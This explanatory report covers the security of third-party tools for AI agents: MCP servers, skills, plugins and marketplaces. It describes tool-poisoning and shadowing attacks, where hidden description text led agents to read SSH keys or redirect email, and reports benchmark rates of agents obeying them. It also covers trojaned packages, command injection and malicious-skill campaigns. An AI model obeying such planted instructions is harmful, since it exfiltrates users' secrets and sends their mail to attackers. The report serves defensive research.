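# Third-party tools and permissions in AI agents: the risks, and how blocking of abnormal tool calls is tested

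## How an agent calls an outside tool

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out through a tool and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next action. A tool can do almost anything software can do, such as search a database, edit a file or send an email. Thousands of these tools come from outside the company that made the agent. Users install them much like browser extensions, often knowing little about the author, and the tools then work with the users' own files and accounts. Security researchers want to know how much harm a malicious or carelessly written tool can do with that access, and whether checking each action before it runs can prevent it.

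Suppose a user asks an assistant to email the March invoice to a customer, and the assistant sends it with a mail tool that a stranger wrote.

### One call, step by step

Before the user types anything, the host (the application the user talks to) collects a list of available tools. Each entry has a name, such as `send_email`, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that lists the arguments the tool accepts. For `send_email`, these are a recipient, a subject line, a body and an attachment. The host puts these entries into the model's context, which is the text the model can read when it produces its next output.

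The host sends the user's request to the model together with that list. The model responds with a tool call, which is structured data containing the name `send_email` and a value for each argument. No email has been sent yet, because the model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic puts it in its developer guide, *How tool use works*. The host reads the call and either runs the operation itself or passes it to the program that will. When the output comes back ("message sent", with a reference number), the host adds it to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. If the model responds with another call, the host repeats the process. If it responds with ordinary text, the loop ends and the user reads that the invoice has been sent. Even this small job might take three rounds: one to find the customer's address in old mail, one to read the invoice file, and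 one to send the email.

The model receives a tool's description, schema and result, but never its code. A mail tool that sends an invoice and also copies it to somebody else can return the same "message sent" as one that sends it only to the intended recipient, so the model cannot detect the extra copy.

### MCP, skills, plugins and marketplaces

Developers once had to write custom code to connect each model to each service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released as an open standard in November 2024, gives models and services a common set of messages, so a mail tool written once works in any host (the application running the model) that supports the standard. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host creates a separate client (a connection handler) for each server. The client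 sends `tools/list` to learn what tools the server offers and `tools/call` to run one. The standard has spread quickly. When the Model Context Protocol project (2026) announced the current version in July, it reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main development kits, though one developer or automated build can account for many downloads.

Here "server" names a role, and the program that fills it can run on the user's own computer or on a remote machine. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes a filesystem server that the Claude Desktop application launches on the user's computer, and a server that the software-monitoring company Sentry runs on its own platform. A local server typically serves a single client, and a remote one serves many. If the invoice were sent through a local mail server, a program on the user's laptop would contact the mail provider directly.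 With a remote server, the laptop would send the recipient, text and attachment to a company on the internet, whose software would then contact the mail provider.

Agents can also gain abilities through skills. In *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), Anthropic described these as folders of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent finds and loads as needed. It published the format as an open standard in December 2025. An invoicing skill might contain instructions for wording the firm's covering emails and a script that turns a spreadsheet into a PDF.

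A plugin packages several such parts. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a plugin can contain skills, MCP servers and hooks. Hooks are commands that the host runs at set moments, such as after every edit. They run without the model proposing anything, so a security check that covers only the model's tool calls misses them. According to Anthropic's plugin documentation, an enabled plugin is part of every session. On every turn, the model's context includes the names and descriptions of the skills it can invoke, even those irrelevant to the task. A skill's full text loads only when the skill is used.

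Users mostly find plugins through a marketplace. In Claude Code, a marketplace is a file that lists plugins and where to fetch each one; Anthropic calls it "a catalog, not a hosted store". Claude Code sorts marketplaces into official, community and third-party tiers by name and origin. A plugin from any tier can run code with the user's privileges.

### Whom the user trusts

To send one invoice, the user relies on a chain of people and programs, most of them unknown to the user. Even the most obvious of these, the tool's author, can be hard to identify. In *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) found two packages with official-looking names for connecting agents to the workplace chat service Slack, although Slack had no official MCP server at the time.

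A listing in a marketplace or registry often proves little about whether a tool is safe. According to Errico and colleagues, the MCP registry requires only proof that a publisher owns a code repository or web domain, and nobody reviews the code or scans it for malware. Anthropic checks connectors against listing criteria before adding them to its own directory, but states that it "does not security-audit or manage any MCP server". Kapner (2026), in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, finds that the plugin marketplace has no central vetting, no code signing (a cryptographic proof of who published a file) and no sandboxing (running a program inside enforced limits).

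A mail server is rarely one person's work. It uses ready-made packages for handling attachments, dates and network connections, and these run inside the same program with the same rights. Someone who takes over one of those packages can reach the invoice without changing the mail tool's own code. Plugins add more layers. The security firm Pluto Security points out that a user who approves a plugin also approves every layer beneath it, usually without listing what those layers are.

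The user also depends on the host, because the host holds the conversation, makes the connections and decides whether a call goes ahead. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security, identify the host as the place where policy takes effect and add that a person's approval there is often the only defence. Finally, the user depends on the model, which can do damage even when there is no attacker. Errico and colleagues describe a "helpful agent" that issues well-formed calls and follows its policies but still discloses something it should not. For example, such an agent, asked to send a customer "the figures for March", might attach the ledger for every customer.

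### What a local tool inherits

When a person starts a program, the operating system ordinarily gives it the rights of that person's account, whatever the program is for. A mail server that the host launches on a laptop can usually open tax returns stored there, read passwords that other programs have left in configuration files, and connect to any address on the internet, even though its advertised job requires none of this. Anthropic's plugin documentation says, "what the plugin runs, it runs as you". Kapner lists the terminal, local files and environment variables (settings shared between programs, which often include secret keys) as things such a program can access.

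The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not limit what a local program reads from the disk. One of its design principles is that a server should not see the whole conversation or look into other servers, but this principle governs only the messages that the host sends. MCP's *Security Policy* states that a malicious local server can already execute any code because someone ran it, and that the channel between host and server "is not a sandbox". Its *Security Best Practices* recommends that hosts start local servers in a sandbox with minimal default privileges and let users grant more where necessary. Hosts are not required to do this, so whether a local server runs in a sandbox depends on the host. Pluto Security observes that the same skill can run inside a sandbox on Anthropic's cloud interface and with the user's full rights in Claude Code on a laptop.

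A remote mail server receives the arguments of each call and any data the user's accounts release to it, but it cannot browse the laptop's folders. The risk comes instead from one server acting for many people. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, warns that such a server uses its own credentials for all its callers, so it must check on every call that the caller is allowed to access the requested record. Without that check, one customer's assistant can fetch another customer's invoices.

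Access to accounts, local or remote, requires credentials, the secrets a program uses to prove who it is or for whom it acts. Instead of handing over a password, a user can approve the mail tool on a consent page. The mail provider then issues an access token, a string that the tool presents with each request. Anyone who holds a token of the common "bearer" type can use it. A token's scopes define what it permits, and there might be separate scopes for sending mail, reading the inbox and deleting messages. The invoice task requires only permission to send, or to send and read if the assistant must look up the address. MCP's security guide advises servers to begin with a small set of scopes and request more when an operation needs them, because anyone who steals a broad token gets access to everything it covers. Practice is looser, and the US National Security Agency noted in May 2026 guidance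 (NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*) that authorization in MCP is optional and that the core specification has no binding rules on when tokens expire or how to revoke them. The July 2026 version tightened other parts of authorization, chiefly how clients register and how they verify which server issued a credential.

### Instructions hidden in data

The model reads everything as text in one context, including the user's request, the tool descriptions, old emails, and the output of the last call. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting text in something the agent will read, to steer it away from what the user wanted. If the assistant searches old mail for the customer's address and one message contains an order to forward financial records, the model may treat that order as part of its job. The attacker only needs to be able to send an email, and doesn't need access to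 the user's computer. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) wrote in a March 2026 post about tool annotations that language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. Planting text in a tool's own description or output is called tool poisoning.

How much an injection can do depends on the combination of tools available to the agent. The same post discusses what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The invoice assistant has all three once it can read files, read mail and send mail, though each ability looks harmless alone. The maintainers therefore treat risk as a property of the whole session rather than of any single server.

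Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, distinguish the danger of injected text from that of an untrusted tool. Injected text corrupts the agent's choice of call or the call's arguments, whereas a malicious tool leaves the call unchanged but does something other than what was requested when it runs. Most of the general-purpose defences they review address the choice of call and rely on the tool doing what its interface describes. That assumption fails when strangers supply the tools.

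### Where a check can sit

A defender has four chances to catch a bad action, each with different evidence available. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) uses a seven-layer model of agents to argue that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This result depends on how Chu defines the layers, with separate trust boundaries, but the invoice example supports the practical point.

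Before installation, a reviewer or scanner can read the package's code, skill text, tool descriptions, dependency list and publisher name. Nothing has run yet, so if the package is rejected, the user only loses access to the tool. The reviewer cannot see what calls the agent will later make to the tool, or any code the tool downloads after installation. For a remote server, the reviewer may only be able to read a description, because the code stays with the server's operator.

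When the user grants access, a consent page can show that the mail tool is requesting permission to read and delete messages as well as send them. For a local server that a user sets up with one click, MCP's security guide requires the host to display the full, exact command before running it. The user still doesn't know how the tool will use its access. A local program may also inherit access to files from the user's account without a separate grant, so no screen mentions those files.

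The host can next check a call after the model has proposed it and before carrying it out. The host can see the tool's name, every argument and the full conversation, so it can compare the invoice's recipient with the customer the user named. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that hosts show the inputs before sending them. Servers may also label their tools, for example as read-only, and a host might use the label to decide whether to ask the user. But the server's author writes the label, and a tool marked read-only can still delete files. The specification tells hosts to distrust labels from untrusted servers. A check at this point examines the request but not the code that will carry it out.

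While the tool runs, the operating system can observe which files it opens, which other programs it starts and which addresses it contacts, and a sandbox or network filter can block any of these actions. But the operating system usually can't determine whether the user asked for an action, such as opening a PDF. If the tool runs on a remote server, the user's machine can observe only the traffic to and from that server. Some harmful actions also look like ordinary work, even under close monitoring. Errico and colleagues cite an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that added a blind copy to the attacker on every message it sent. The hidden copy would go out with the original to the same mail service, so a filter that checked only the connection's destination would have let it through.

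## Malicious tools and honest tools with flaws

The unofficial Postmark server did its damage through code that the model never receives. Other malicious tools work through text that the model does receive, and some tools are harmful only because their authors made a mistake. A defender may therefore find the signs of trouble in the model's context, in the arguments of a call, or only in what the program does when it runs.

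### Orders hidden in a tool's description

The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the agent-security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. The company's researchers built an MCP server with a single tool that added two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read a configuration file and the user's SSH key (a secret file for logging in to other computers) and pass their contents in an extra argument. When the researchers connected the server to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and used the tool, the agent read both files and sent their contents to the server. Cursor showed the user an approval dialog for the call, but the dialog shortened the arguments, and the key was not visible even in the extended view.

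In a second experiment, the agent also had a trusted server for sending email. This time the adding tool's description included the claim that all email had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. The agent sent the user's messages there, although the user had named a different recipient, and it showed the change only in the arguments of the call. Invariant Labs calls this attack shadowing, and it works without anyone running the adding tool. In the invoice example, a calculator the user had installed long ago and forgotten could divert the March invoice even though the mail tool worked as its author intended.

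Both demonstrations used one editor, so they showed that the attack was possible but not how often it would work. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement in *MCPTox*. They wrote 1,348 test cases for 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, drafting the cases with language models and checking them by hand. In each case, the model is given the server's real tools plus one poisoned tool, and then an ordinary request. The attack counts as a success only if the model calls one of the real tools to carry out the planted instruction, for example by reading a key file or changing an email's recipient. If the model calls the poisoned tool itself, the attack counts as a failure.

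The average attack success rate over 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases. Wang and colleagues also took attack texts that older prompt-injection benchmarks had placed in tool outputs and moved them into tool descriptions, where almost none of them worked. A good score on the older benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles a poisoned description.

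MCPTox records the calls that models propose but does not run them, and it covers models from 2024 and 2025. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested newer models and ran the calls. They gave each agent two servers, an honest one with tools for handling files and sending data over the web, and a malicious one with a poisoned tool. A folder on the machine held a planted secret, and a separate program logged any message that reached the attacker's address. The user's request was harmless. Over three days in July 2026, they ran 45 attack scenarios against 18 models in 12 setups, for a total of 9,720 combinations. Eleven of the setups were agent frameworks, such as LangChain and CrewAI, and the other was OpenAI's plain interface.

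Excluding errors and unsupported combinations, the attack succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 runs (22.9%). In 255 runs, about 3% of the total, the planted secret reached the attacker's address. In another 487, a message arrived without the secret. In the remaining 1,371 successes, the agent followed the planted instruction but no message arrived. The 3% figure probably understates the danger. In 1,067 of those 1,371 runs, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which the researchers had built only to record the call, but a real attacker would have received whatever the call contained.

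The rates for individual models lie far from the average. These are 12 of the 18:

| Model | Successful attacks | Runs counted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22 | 534 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
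| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| GLM-5 | 129 | 530 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 | 529 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to hijack, which they attributed to the models' skill at following instructions. This is no longer generally true. Anthropic's three newest models in the July test stayed below 2%, well under the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Mistral's newer model did about twice as badly as its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely cause is how much each developer invests in safety training. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

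The rates also depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1's rate was above 60% in MCPTox but 3.6% here, where the attack texts and the definition of success were different. A low rate on 45 fixed scenarios might not hold against an attacker who adapted the wording to one model. A model that recognises an attack also does not always resist it. In four of its ten failed runs, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the description as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

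The software around the model gave little protection. Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' code and found none that checked a tool's description before passing it to the model. Nine of the twelve setups had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Two had lower rates by accident. AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing call that the attack required, and Pydantic AI (16.6%) does not load two tools with the same name, which stopped 250 runs before anything reached the model. The framework still mattered for some models. Llama 4 Maverick's rate, for example, varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar setups. The researchers sent five reports of the problem to four vendors, who rejected all of them.

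Better models may also help against some attacks but not others. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on tools that web pages offer to an agent. In one attack that relied on the wording of a description, agents called the malicious tool 74% of the time on average with the older models and 59% with the newer ones. In another, the rate fell from 52% to 39%. But two attacks on the way WebMCP registers tools succeeded every time with the older models and still succeeded in 94% and 100% of cases with the newer ones.

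A host can look for evidence of tool poisoning in the text the model reads, which contains the planted order, and in the calls the model makes. If the model follows the order, a call usually shows the result, such as a file the task did not need or a recipient the user did not name. Detecting the order automatically is hard. Shaikh and Montaruli tried a scanner that searched descriptions for suspicious patterns, and it rejected only 20 of the 45 attack scenarios, along with 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. Examining the call can work better, provided that the host shows or checks the full arguments, which Cursor's dialog in 2025 did not.

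### Hostile code behind a normal interface

A tool trojan has an ordinary description and returns ordinary output, but its code also does something the user did not ask for. The best-known example is postmark-mcp, which the security company Koi called the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

Postmark had published its MCP server on GitHub but not on npm, the registry from which JavaScript developers install packages. According to The Hacker News (2025), an outside developer uploaded a copy to npm under the same name on 15 September 2025. Postmark later said it had no involvement with the package.

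The first versions sent email as advertised. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that blind-copied every outgoing message to the developer. Koi, whose software monitors packages for changes in behaviour, noticed the line and asked the developer to explain it. He did not reply, but he deleted the package from npm. This stopped new installations, but existing copies would keep sending him mail until users removed the package.

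The agent could not see that the tool was malicious. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* includes the package's code, in which the sending tool accepts a recipient, a subject, a body and a few optional fields, none of them for blind copies. The code adds the extra address after the call arrives, then returns a success message with the recipient and subject that the model supplied. If the invoice assistant had used this tool, the host could have checked every argument against the user's request and found them all correct. A person reviewing each call by hand would have approved it too.

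The size of the theft is uncertain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week. It assumed that a fifth of these were in active use, at about 300 organisations that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, and so estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the developer. Koi called this a guess. The Hacker News reported 1,643 downloads in total. Only two days passed between the first upload and the hostile version, although both Koi and Postmark describe an author who built up trust over fifteen versions. Koi also warns that a tool can behave well for months before turning malicious, which may happen in other cases.

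Postmark advises people to avoid any package that uses its name but isn't in its documentation, and that check would have exposed postmark-mcp. People who installed Anthropic's Claude Code extension from Cursor's marketplace on 29 October 2026 had no such warning, because an altered copy appeared under the genuine extension's name.

According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attack began at Fireworks, a firm that supplied Cursor with model training and inference. Fireworks had exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it. The attacker used the key to open a store of old coding-agent sessions, a few of which still contained credentials. The attacker used these to get into other services that Cursor used, and took more credentials there. One of those allowed the attacker to place altered copies of the extension directly in the cache from which the marketplace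 served downloads. The copies stayed there for about 11 hours, and Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 users received one.

OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that the fake extension matched the genuine one except for a single file, in which 66 extra lines ran before the normal code. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, those lines sent the attacker details of the computer, such as the username and public internet address. They also added the attacker's key to the list of keys that may log in remotely, tried to switch on the remote-login service, and installed background scripts that tried to connect to the attacker's server about once a minute. On most machines the attacker could not have logged in, because switching on the service requires administrator rights that the extension did not have. But the key and the scripts could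 remain after the user uninstalled the extension.

A day after the attack, OpenSourceMalware reported that the malicious version came from Open VSX, the public registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace, and that someone had compromised Anthropic's official extension. But Cursor said on 13 November that Open VSX never had the malware and that Anthropic did not publish the malicious copy. Cursor's account is more convincing because the company had two weeks to examine its own systems and concluded that the tampering happened there.

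The evidence of harm from postmark-mcp and the false extension was in what their code did, not in the text the model read or the arguments of a call. The mail tool acted only when called, but the false extension ran when the editor started, so a check on the agent's calls would have had no call to examine. The mail tool added a recipient to a message that was going to Postmark anyway, which is easy to miss. The extension changed the list of login keys and contacted an unfamiliar server, which software that watches files and network connections is much more likely to notice.

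### Mistakes in honest tools

Suppose the invoice assistant has a tool that turns spreadsheets into PDFs by running a conversion program. The easiest way to write this tool is to join the program's name and the file's name into one line of text and pass it to the shell, which interprets typed commands. In the shell, certain characters end one command and start another. If the tool inserts the file name without checking it, a name containing such characters can make the shell run a second command with all the user's permissions, a problem known as command injection.

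File operations have a similar weakness. A tool that should read only the invoices folder may accept a path that leads out of it. Developers can prevent both mistakes with ordinary care. They can pass the file name to the conversion program as a separate argument, so that the shell never interprets it, and check where a path leads before deciding whether to allow it.

These flaws are older than AI agents, but agents make them easier to reach because the model fills in the arguments and may take a file name from an email that an attacker wrote. The dangerous value can also come from a server. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to MCP systems, describes a flaw in mcp-remote, a package that acts as an MCP client. When a client prepares to log in to a server, the server sends it the web address to use. A malicious server could send mcp-remote a specially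 written address that made the user's computer run a command. Shen and colleagues report that hundreds of thousands of developer environments were exposed to this flaw, though not necessarily attacked.

A bad file name is visible in the arguments of the call, but whoever checks the call must also know what the tool will do with the name, because the same characters are harmless in a tool that handles them properly. With mcp-remote, checking the calls would have revealed nothing, because the address arrived during login.

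Two tools can also be free of such mistakes and still leak data when the agent uses one after the other, which is the danger in the "lethal trifecta". Shen and colleagues describe a real case from early 2025, when attackers added malicious files to public GitHub repositories. When a developer's assistant read one of these files, instructions in the text steered it into using a second tool to send out data from the developer's private repositories. The harm showed only in the order of the calls and the source of the data, so a check that examined each call alone would have allowed both the read and the write.

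The obvious remedy is to stop data passing between tools, but this also prevents agents from completing some tasks. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) estimated both effects in *Breaking the Protocol* by connecting agents to several MCP servers, one of them controlled by an attacker. With no barrier between servers, which is MCP's default, cross-server attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time and agents completed 94.2% of their tasks. When the user had to approve each transfer between servers, attack success fell to 31.7% and task completion to 87.4%. When no data could cross, attack success fell to 8.7% and task completion to 61.8%. Many useful tasks require data to move between servers. For example, an agent may need to read a settings file and then query the database it names.

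The figures are rough. The three models date from 2024, and the middle result assumes that users read every request carefully, which Maloyan and Namiot themselves doubt. They also report the success rate of cross-server attacks against their proposed protocol extension as 31.7% in one place and 8.7% in another.

### Whose fault is an unsafe command?

In April 2026 the security company OX Security argued that MCP itself contained a serious flaw. A host starts a local MCP server by running a command from its settings. OX's researchers were studying GPT Researcher, an open-source agent that let users supply this command, and found that any command they entered ran on the machine hosting the agent, even if it did not start a working MCP server. They first suspected a LangChain adapter, then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's original MCP code.

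OX Security also reported that it had run commands on six live services belonging to companies with paying customers. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*, OX's researchers made more than 30 disclosures to software projects and obtained ten entries in the public vulnerability catalogue, all rated high or critical. The article also gives OX's estimate that 200,000 servers were at risk, which again counts exposed servers, not break-ins.

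LangChain and Anthropic both said this was expected behaviour. Anthropic added that it did not consider the report a valid vulnerability because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with adapters that start local servers and to make developers responsible for securing their own code. OX Security replied that tens of thousands of developers, most without security training, could not each be expected to find and fix a danger in the official code they had built on.

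The two sides seem to have different machines in mind. On a personal laptop, somebody who can edit the host's settings can usually run any command already, so Anthropic's answer makes sense. On a public web service, a stranger may be filling in the settings, and the command runs on the company's server with access to the company's data. Developers who allow this have made a mistake, and judging by the number of disclosures, many do. A safer default in the shared code would protect projects whose developers don't know about the problem. It might also break tools that depend on the current behaviour. Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, suggested to ITPro that this was a reason for the refusal to patch it.

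This kind of harm bypasses the model. The command is in the host's settings and runs before the server has listed any tools, so no sign of it appears in the model's context or in a tool call. A defender has to check who is allowed to change those settings and which commands the host will run.

### How bad servers reach users

In January 2026, Maloyan and Namiot published a survey of 127 installation guides for MCP servers, and divided the ways in which a malicious server could reach a user into four:

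| Route | Share |
|---|---|
| Typosquatting: the attacker registers a name almost identical to that of a genuine package | 34% |
| Supply-chain compromise: the attacker takes over something that a popular server depends on | 28% |
| Social engineering: a tutorial or other documentation sends users to a malicious repository | 23% |
| Marketplace poisoning: the attacker gets a bad bundle into an editor's extension marketplace | 15% |

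These percentages are shares of the 127 guides counted, not of actual attacks. Maloyan and Namiot do not explain how they chose the guides, how they decided which route each one belonged to, or what they did with a guide that exposed its readers to more than one. The list is useful as a set of things to check, but the percentages are too poorly documented to rank the dangers.

Maloyan and Namiot also found in the survey that 73% of the guides told readers to download and run a server directly from a GitHub address, without checking that the files were the ones the author had published. Anyone who follows such a guide runs whatever files are at that address at the time.

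The two trojans in this section also show why a route's share of guides is a poor measure of its danger. The malicious postmark-mcp package used the genuine project's exact name, which was still unclaimed on npm, and was downloaded 1,643 times before it disappeared. The fake Claude Code extension came through a marketplace, the route with the smallest share in the survey, and may have reached up to 5,000 people in 11 hours.

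## Scanning tools before installation

A marketplace can check a tool when its author uploads it, and a user can check it again before installing it. Much of the evidence on how well this works is about skills.

### What scanners examine

The oldest method compares a tool's files with the signatures of known malware. VirusTotal, for example, scans each file with many antivirus programs. A match is strong evidence that a file is malicious. But new malware has no signature yet, and a harmful instruction written in plain English may never have one.

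Other scanners read the code and look for suspicious features. *Malicious Or Not* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scanner from Cisco that examines a skill without running it. The scanner searches files for known malicious patterns, checks compiled Python files for hidden logic, and looks for dangerous sequences of shell commands. It also traces how data moves through a script, for instance from a private file to an outside address.

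Fixed rules work poorly on ordinary language, so many scanners also use a language model to check whether a skill's instructions fit its stated purpose. A model might flag, for example, an invoicing skill that requests the passwords saved in the user's browser. Accuracy depends on the model. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) compares several models inside the same scanner on a benchmark of 5,520 cases. The best found nearly all the dangerous skills, but false-positive rates varied considerably.

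A scanner can also run the skill in a sandbox stocked with fake files and accounts. The system in *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) records the agent's tool calls, the files that scripts open and the programs they start. A fake file may hold a planted secret, called a canary. If the canary appears in an outgoing message, the skill has probably leaked it. *SkillSentry* (2026) adds a control by running each task twice from the same starting state, once with the skill and once without. It reports a problem only if the unauthorised effect appears in the run with the skill, because an agent can also act strangely without the skill.

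A clean run does little to show that a skill is safe, because the agent may refuse the task or never use the skill, or the hidden code may run only under a condition that the test does not create. *From Instructions to Exploits* therefore classes such runs as inconclusive. Running a skill also takes more work than reading it, so researchers often run only the skills that an easier check has already picked out. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites an earlier study by Liu and colleagues, who collected 98,380 skills and ran 4,287 of them (4.4%). With this method, a malicious skill that the easier check misses never runs in the sandbox.

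### The ClawHub campaign

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is its marketplace for skills. In January 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy's emergency response team (Antiy CERT). The first malicious skill appeared on 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 more, 354 of them from one account. Koi disclosed the campaign the next day and named it ClawHavoc.

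The skills were presented as tools for tracking cryptocurrency wallets, summarising YouTube videos or connecting to Google's office software. Their documentation looked professional, but it included an instruction to first install a helper program, which was malware. On Macs it stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The malware was on other websites, and the evidence inside the skill was the instruction to download it, so a scanner that checked only the skill's scripts could have missed it.

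Published counts of malicious skills on ClawHub range from 341 to 1,184, mainly because researchers counted different things at different times. Koi (2026) used an OpenClaw agent to audit all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace, and a human researcher checked every finding. They found 341 malicious skills, 335 of them from a single campaign. By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had raised its total to 824 after an update that covered newer uploads and about 25 new categories of attack.

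Antiy CERT reached its total of 1,184 packages by searching ClawHub's whole upload history up to 5 February, including skills the marketplace had already removed. Two of the 12 accounts responsible had uploaded 1,067 of the packages. The total of 1,184 may include several versions of the same skill, though Antiy CERT does not say. None of the three totals is a number of victims.

ClawHub's operators removed many of the skills by hand and added a button for reporting others. The site automatically hid any skill that three different users had reported. Reporting depends on users noticing the problem, and some will already have installed the skill by then. When Antiy CERT published its report, 60 malicious packages from one account were still available, with 14,285 downloads in total.

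### What Snyk counted

In early February, researchers at the security company Snyk analysed 3,984 skills from the same marketplace with a scanner that combines fixed rules and language models. They checked the flagged skills by hand and confirmed that 76 were malicious (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*). Eight of the 76 were still available when the report came out.

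The 76 are an undercount, because the researchers did not have time to check every skill the scanner flagged. They counted each combination of author and skill name once, however many versions it had, but counted copies under a new name or author separately. By contrast, *ClawdPwned* audited 2,556 ClawHub skills against a general list of language-model risks and identified 49 as "likely malicious".

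Snyk's scanner found at least one critical issue in 534 skills, or 13.4%. It counts an issue as critical if it looks like prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download. Nobody had confirmed most of these findings, so 13.4% is not the share of malicious skills. A Snyk blog post about the study had "1467 Malicious Payloads" in its title, but in the technical report 1,467 is the number of skills with an issue of some other severity, such as careless handling of passwords.

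Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that their critical-level detectors caught 90–100% of the confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most-used skills on another marketplace, skills.sh. The detection rate is weak evidence because the researchers had found those malicious skills by checking what the same scanner flagged, so the test excluded any it had missed. The popular skills may also be less likely to trigger false alarms than the average upload.

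### Why marketplaces flag so many skills

By March 2026 the large marketplaces displayed scan results alongside their skills. Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 different skills from three marketplaces and GitHub, and found that ClawHub marked 46.8% of its skills as suspicious, Skills.sh 23.0% and SkillsDirectory 6.0%.

Scanners also disagree about skills on the same site, so differences between the marketplaces' skills are not the whole explanation. On ClawHub, Cisco's scanner flagged 16.7% of the skills it examined and OpenClaw's own scanner flagged 41.9%. On Skills.sh, five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 by only one, and 33 by all five.

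Scanning is difficult partly because legitimate skills need dangerous abilities. An invoicing skill reads customer records and sends email, and so does a skill that steals customer records. A scanner that checks only for those abilities will flag both. Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that scanners raised many false alarms because they examined each skill without the project it belonged to.

To test this, they took skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own classifier, based on GPT-5.3, had rated as high risk. They randomly sampled 3,000 pairings of a skill with a GitHub repository and successfully downloaded 2,887. A language model then compared each skill with part of the repository's documentation and code. Only 15 of the pairings (0.52%) involved a repository that looked suspicious and was not a security tool. Two researchers also inspected 18 repositories by hand and judged them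 all harmless. The automated comparison cost about $24 for the whole sample, so a marketplace could afford to repeat it regularly.

These results suggest that most of the flags were false alarms, but the true share of malicious skills could be well above 0.52%. The model judged the repository, and an attacker can put a malicious skill in a repository that looks ordinary. The fake Postmark server, for example, was a copy of a genuine project with one added line. The manual check was also small. If 15% of the flagged repositories had been malicious, a random sample of 18 would still have contained none about one time in twenty. The re-examination left out ClawHub, where the known campaign took place, because its skills have no surrounding repository to compare them with.

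### Tests with known answers

Researchers can measure false alarms and misses directly only by testing on skills already known to be malicious or harmless. Three benchmarks provide such skills. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) uses 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills for its final test, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) has 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) is a separate project from *MalSkillBench*, despite the similar name.

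| Benchmark | Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco | 91% | 55% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Cisco | 6.5% | 0.4% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillFortify | 55.3% | 42.1% |
| *MalSkillBench* | VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| *MalSkillBench* | Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| *MalSkillBench* | Most balanced detector | 86.6% | 15.5% |

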